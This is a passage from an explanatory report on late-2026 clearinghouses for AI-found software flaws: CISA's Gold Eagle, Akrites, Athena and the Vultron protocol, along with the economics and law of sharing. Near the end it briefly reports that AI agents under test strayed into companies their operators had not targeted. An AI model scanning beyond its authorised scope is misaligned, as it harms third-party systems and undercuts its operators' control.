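CISA gave a narrower description in August. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that Gold Eagle handles the first stage of triage for the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). This is a platform where CISA's staff, the finder and the company or project responsible for the software can discuss a flaw privately. A report should move through the system as follows:

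1. An organisation submits findings that it made with AI. Anyone with a traditional vulnerability report still uses VINCE directly.
2. Gold Eagle checks the findings and removes duplicates.
3. Findings that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open cases in VINCE.
4. A CISA analyst connects the finder with the software's supplier, who confirms the flaw and prepares a fix.
5. The supplier releases the fix, and CISA can publish an advisory. Gold Eagle is also supposed to tell operators which repairs are most urgent.

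CISA was looking for duplicate reports before Gold Eagle existed. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) shows that its disclosure team compares each new report with existing CVEs, earlier cases and publications. These comparisons cannot detect a report of the same flaw that another finder has sent only to the maintainers. Gold Eagle would miss that report too, unless the other finder or the maintainers shared it.

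The platform behind Gold Eagle soon changed. CISA had used VINCE, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, since 2020, but on 17 September it switched to VINCE-NT, which it manages itself. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists better support for cases with many parties among the improvements. CISA planned to move active cases over the following weeks but leave inactive ones in the old system, so an analyst checking for duplicates may have to search both systems.

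### How much of Gold Eagle works?

The table compares what officials announced in July with what later public descriptions support.

| Task | Officials' account in July | Public record by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating scans | Would reduce duplicate scanning and had begun to coordinate the verification of scans | CISA's August description concerns incoming reports, not planned scans |
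| Checking and merging findings | Already under way | CISA has described this stage, but there are no known figures for its results |
| Sharing findings safely | Administrators were still building a system to prevent leaks | Disclosure goes through VINCE, now VINCE-NT |
| Repairing flaws | Government and industry engineers would work on fixes together | No known count of completed repairs |

The evidence therefore supports the claim that Gold Eagle has a system for receiving reports, but not that it coordinates who scans what. There appear to be no public figures for how many reports it has received or how many duplicates it has removed. Judging its performance would require knowing how many duplicates it kept from reaching maintainers and how often it wrongly merged two different flaws, as some systems did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

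Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that outside experts considered the government's promises overblown from the start but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* said the programme appeared to be "CISA with some extra bits". That is a fair description of the documented part, though improving an existing system may be more useful than building a separate one.

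CISA also has limited money and staff. The White House presented Gold Eagle as using existing authorities and resources. In October, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, said CISA was issuing fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). An automated first stage could save staff time, but someone still has to manage each case it opens.

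### Akrites and Athena

The Linux Foundation announced Akrites, a joint effort to repair and disclose flaws in critical open-source software. Its founding members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several banks and security companies. They contribute engineers, expertise and money to a shared response team that follows one disclosure process.

Akrites is meant to replace dozens of separate reports and repairs with a single point of contact for maintainers, according to Converge Digest. If one team writes the fix, its members don't have to reconcile several patches afterwards. Cursor's planner prevented conflicts between coding agents in a similar way. Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody looks after. Merging reports about an abandoned library doesn't help its users unless somebody repairs it.

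Chainguard's Athena gives its members more of a head start. Members submit findings through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when each flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version has already fixed it. It then builds repaired versions of the affected software, which members can use for 30 days before disclosure.

| | Akrites | Athena |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Linux Foundation | Chainguard |
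| Founding members | About 20, including AI laboratories, cloud companies and banks | 11 named, including Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker and JPMorgan Chase |
| Who writes repairs | A shared response team working with maintainers | Chainguard |
| Early access to repairs | Emphasises confidentiality until patches are ready | Members receive repaired versions 30 days before disclosure |
| Published results | No known figures | 20,000 findings processed and 2,000 patches across 500 projects at launch |

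Athena's figures come from its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, in Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, so fewer than 18,000 real flaws may have remained unfixed. Lorenc said the first coordinated disclosures were about a month away, so members may have had most of the 2,000 patches while other users had none.

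Athena could still benefit everyone if it later passes good patches to the maintainers, as Chainguard promises it will. A better measure would be how many of its patches the maintainers accepted and how many users installed them. Akrites has chosen a similar measure. SecurityWeek quotes the Linux Foundation as saying it will judge success by "patch deployment, not publication".

Akrites was to go live in September, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine, which left little time to produce results by the end of the year. So the lack of figures is only weak evidence that it isn't working.

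### Vultron's states and messages

Organisations working on the same flaw need to agree on what stage the work has reached. *Designing Vultron* (2022), by Allen Householder of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a protocol that lets them do this while each keeps its own tracking system. Vultron defines the possible states of a case and the messages that participants send when a state changes.

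- *The report.* Each participant records whether it has received the report and whether it considers it valid. It then accepts the work or defers it, and eventually closes the report. One participant may have accepted a report that another is still checking.
- *The embargo.* The participants begin with no embargo. Somebody can propose one, which becomes active when the others accept. They can later revise it or end it.
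- *The case.* Six yes-or-no facts describe the flaw itself. The first three are whether the supplier knows about it, whether a fix is ready, and whether users have installed the fix. The others are whether the public knows about the flaw, whether a way to exploit it is public, and whether anyone has seen an attack.

The first three facts become true in a fixed order, since a supplier can't prepare a fix for a flaw it doesn't know about. That allows four combinations. The last three allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a case has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states.

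Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a library that a Linux distributor also ships. The agent sends the maintainers a "report submission" message and an "embargo proposal" of 30 days. The maintainers accept the embargo, check the report and send a "report valid" message. They then bring in the distributor, which must also accept the embargo. When the patch is finished, the maintainers send a "fix ready" message so that everyone can prepare for release. If the distributor sees an attack before the release, it sends an "attacks observed" message, and the participants should end the embargo so that users can protect themselves.

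Without a shared protocol, the distributor might not know whom to tell, or might assume that the maintainers had already seen the attack. In the PHP case, Amazon recorded an attempted attack three days before details of the flaws began to leak. If Amazon had recognised the attack immediately and belonged to the group handling the embargo, its warning could have brought the release forward.

If participants propose embargoes of different lengths, Vultron favours accepting the shortest and then negotiating an extension, so that an embargo is in place while they discuss a longer one.

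The protocol addresses only part of the coordination problem. Participants can use it to announce that a fix is ready, but not to check whether two patches will work together, and it doesn't cover planned scans. Somebody still has to recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. Software can enforce the order of states, but participants can still lie or leak secrets. Householder's publication presents a design and doesn't report a trial with real companies.

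### Do several clearinghouses recreate the problem?

Someone who found a vulnerability in late 2026 could report it to Gold Eagle, Akrites, Athena, a bounty company, the linux-distros mailing list or the maintainers. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, also lists an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, and a new state programme in California. Each of these channels can merge only the reports it receives.

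A simple calculation shows how quickly this reduces the benefit. Suppose two people find the same flaw, and each independently has a probability *c* of reporting it to some clearinghouse. If there are *k* clearinghouses of equal size, finders choose among them at random, and the clearinghouses don't compare reports, the chance that one of them receives both reports is

*c*²/*k*

| Share of finders who use a clearinghouse | One clearinghouse | Two | Three |
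|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 8% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 33% |

Even a single clearinghouse that half of all finders use would catch only a quarter of the duplicates. Real finders don't choose at random, though. A few large companies may send most of the reports, so a clearinghouse that recruits them could do better than the table suggests.

Overlapping membership helps only if the shared members pass information along. Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase are founding members of both Akrites and Athena. If one of them sends a finding to both and the two schemes don't share what they receive, the maintainers may get two reports and two proposed repairs for the same discovery. Chainguard warns that fragmentation would leave "no shared truth about what's actually fixed", although it runs one of the competing schemes.

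Several clearinghouses could work well together if they exchanged case numbers and the status of each case, as Vultron allows, or divided responsibility by type of software. Akrites plans to coordinate with government programmes, and CISA says Gold Eagle should supplement private work. These plans are useful, but neither creates a shared list of open cases.

A single clearinghouse for everyone would be simpler, but it would be a single point of failure. A finder in another country might not want to report to the US government, and an open-source project might prefer not to depend on a company that sells repaired software. Getting more people to take part therefore requires some fragmentation.

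### A list worth stealing

A clearinghouse holds descriptions of many unfixed flaws, so a thief who broke in could attack many systems at once. Pooling adds this larger collection to the copies that finders and maintainers already hold.

By Little's law, the average number of unfixed flaws in the store equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay there. A clearinghouse that received 100 real flaws a week and needed ten weeks to get each one fixed would hold about 1,000. If repairs took four weeks, it would hold about 400. Faster repair therefore protects users and also leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to steal from the store. If a clearinghouse collects findings faster than anyone can fix them, the store keeps growing and becomes a more attractive target.

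Encryption and restricted access protect less against leaks by members than against outsiders, and every added member makes a leak more likely. Anyone who obtained one of Athena's private versions could also compare it with the public version and work out what had changed. Chainguard itself released the PHP fix ahead of schedule in October.

Finders may also worry about what the government will do with their reports. The NSA helps protect American systems, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, and unfixed flaws can help it do that. The executive order doesn't say whether the agencies may use flaws reported to Gold Eagle to gather intelligence. A clear public rule against this would probably encourage more companies to take part.

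### Members who take more than they give

Security information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so each member of an exchange would like the others to do the work. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled this in *Sharing information on computer systems security* (2003). In their model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, but it also leads each firm to spend less, so overall security can rise or fall. Without some further incentive, firms withhold their own information and try to benefit from the others' spending.

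As a simplified example, suppose firms A and B each want $1 million worth of protection, and every dollar one firm spends gives the other 50 cents' worth if the spender shares what it learns.

| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both share | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| Only A shares | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

If both firms share, each saves a third of its money. But if A shares, B can save even more by sharing nothing. A then gains nothing from taking part and has little reason to continue, so both may return to the first row.

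CISA's earlier programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, had few contributors. From 2016 it let companies and agencies exchange signs of attack, such as malicious internet addresses, automatically and for free. In June 2018 Nextgov reported, using Department of Homeland Security figures, that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving data but only six were contributing any. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Participation fell to its lowest level since 2017. A main cause of the decline was that one important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, so the programme had depended heavily on a single source.

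Exchanges for flaw reports may attract more contributors than exchanges for signs of attack did, because a company that reports a flaw in a library it uses also gets its own copy repaired, while sharing an attacker's address mostly helps others. New industry programmes add further incentives. Athena gives members who submit findings a summary of what the whole coalition has found, and Akrites' founders commit engineers and money. Members may still not share their best findings early, especially if they sell security products and want the credit.

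### Fear of liability and the 2015 Act

Companies also worry that what they share could be used against them. A report might reveal that a company knew about a flaw and didn't fix it, and rivals who agree on which products each will search could draw scrutiny from competition authorities. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA) protects companies from some of these risks when they share threat information with the government or each other.

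Congress let the Act lapse twice but renewed it before it could lapse again on 30 September 2026. The dates come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
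| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

In early December the Act was therefore in force but close to expiring. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long extension unless it includes a provision against government pressure on social media companies.

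People involved disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, a senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act expired. Daniel hasn't seen much change in how companies share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. The companies in his group already share, so they have contracts and habits to rely on. Gold Eagle has to attract new participants, so any reluctance to start sharing probably matters more there.

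Renewing the Act would leave some questions open. Wiley's guide advises companies to check whether the Act covers everything they do through Gold Eagle and suggests contracts as a possible backup. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported experts' concern that doubts about liability make companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. The Act predates today's AI systems and doesn't mention them, so although its protections may cover a flaw found by AI, a company's lawyers may want more certainty.

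### Repairs are the slower step

An exchange that speeds up discovery can add to maintainers' work. Many projects already struggle to triage the reports they receive, and merging duplicates would only partly help. If a quarter of reports are repeats, as Bagnall's estimate for Samba implies, a perfect clearinghouse would remove only that quarter. If the number of reports doubled over the same period, as it did at curl, maintainers would still have 50% more to read than before.

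Clearinghouses can do more if they supply people and money for repairs. Akrites' response team and Athena's patches are meant to do this, and Gold Eagle has promised government and industry engineers. Clearinghouses can also tell users which repairs matter most. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August. In September the agency announced that it would stop publishing its weekly list of vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

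Organizations may know which flaws to fix first and still not fix them. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch, but it has no such power over most private companies. In June it gave agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. A three-day deadline leaves little time to test whether a new patch conflicts with earlier ones, so agencies that patch faster will need better ways to detect and undo a faulty repair.

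### Attackers outside the exchange

A clearinghouse can reduce duplicate reports and patch conflicts even though attackers will not announce their scans to it, because those collisions happen among defenders.

An exchange can do only so much about misattribution. A probe that matches a list of planned scans is probably harmless. If there is no match, the sender could be an attacker, a researcher who has never heard of the list, or a member's agent that has strayed from its instructions. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing would not have appeared on any list for the companies they entered, because their operators had not planned for them to go there.

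An attacker who joined an exchange, or stole a member's password, could time an intrusion to coincide with an announced scan and hope that defenders ignored the extra traffic. Announcing a hired test could also spoil it, as a label would. An exchange could reduce both problems by answering questions about particular probes instead of showing every member the full schedule. Defenders would still need to watch what an announced scanner does, as they would with a labelled agent.
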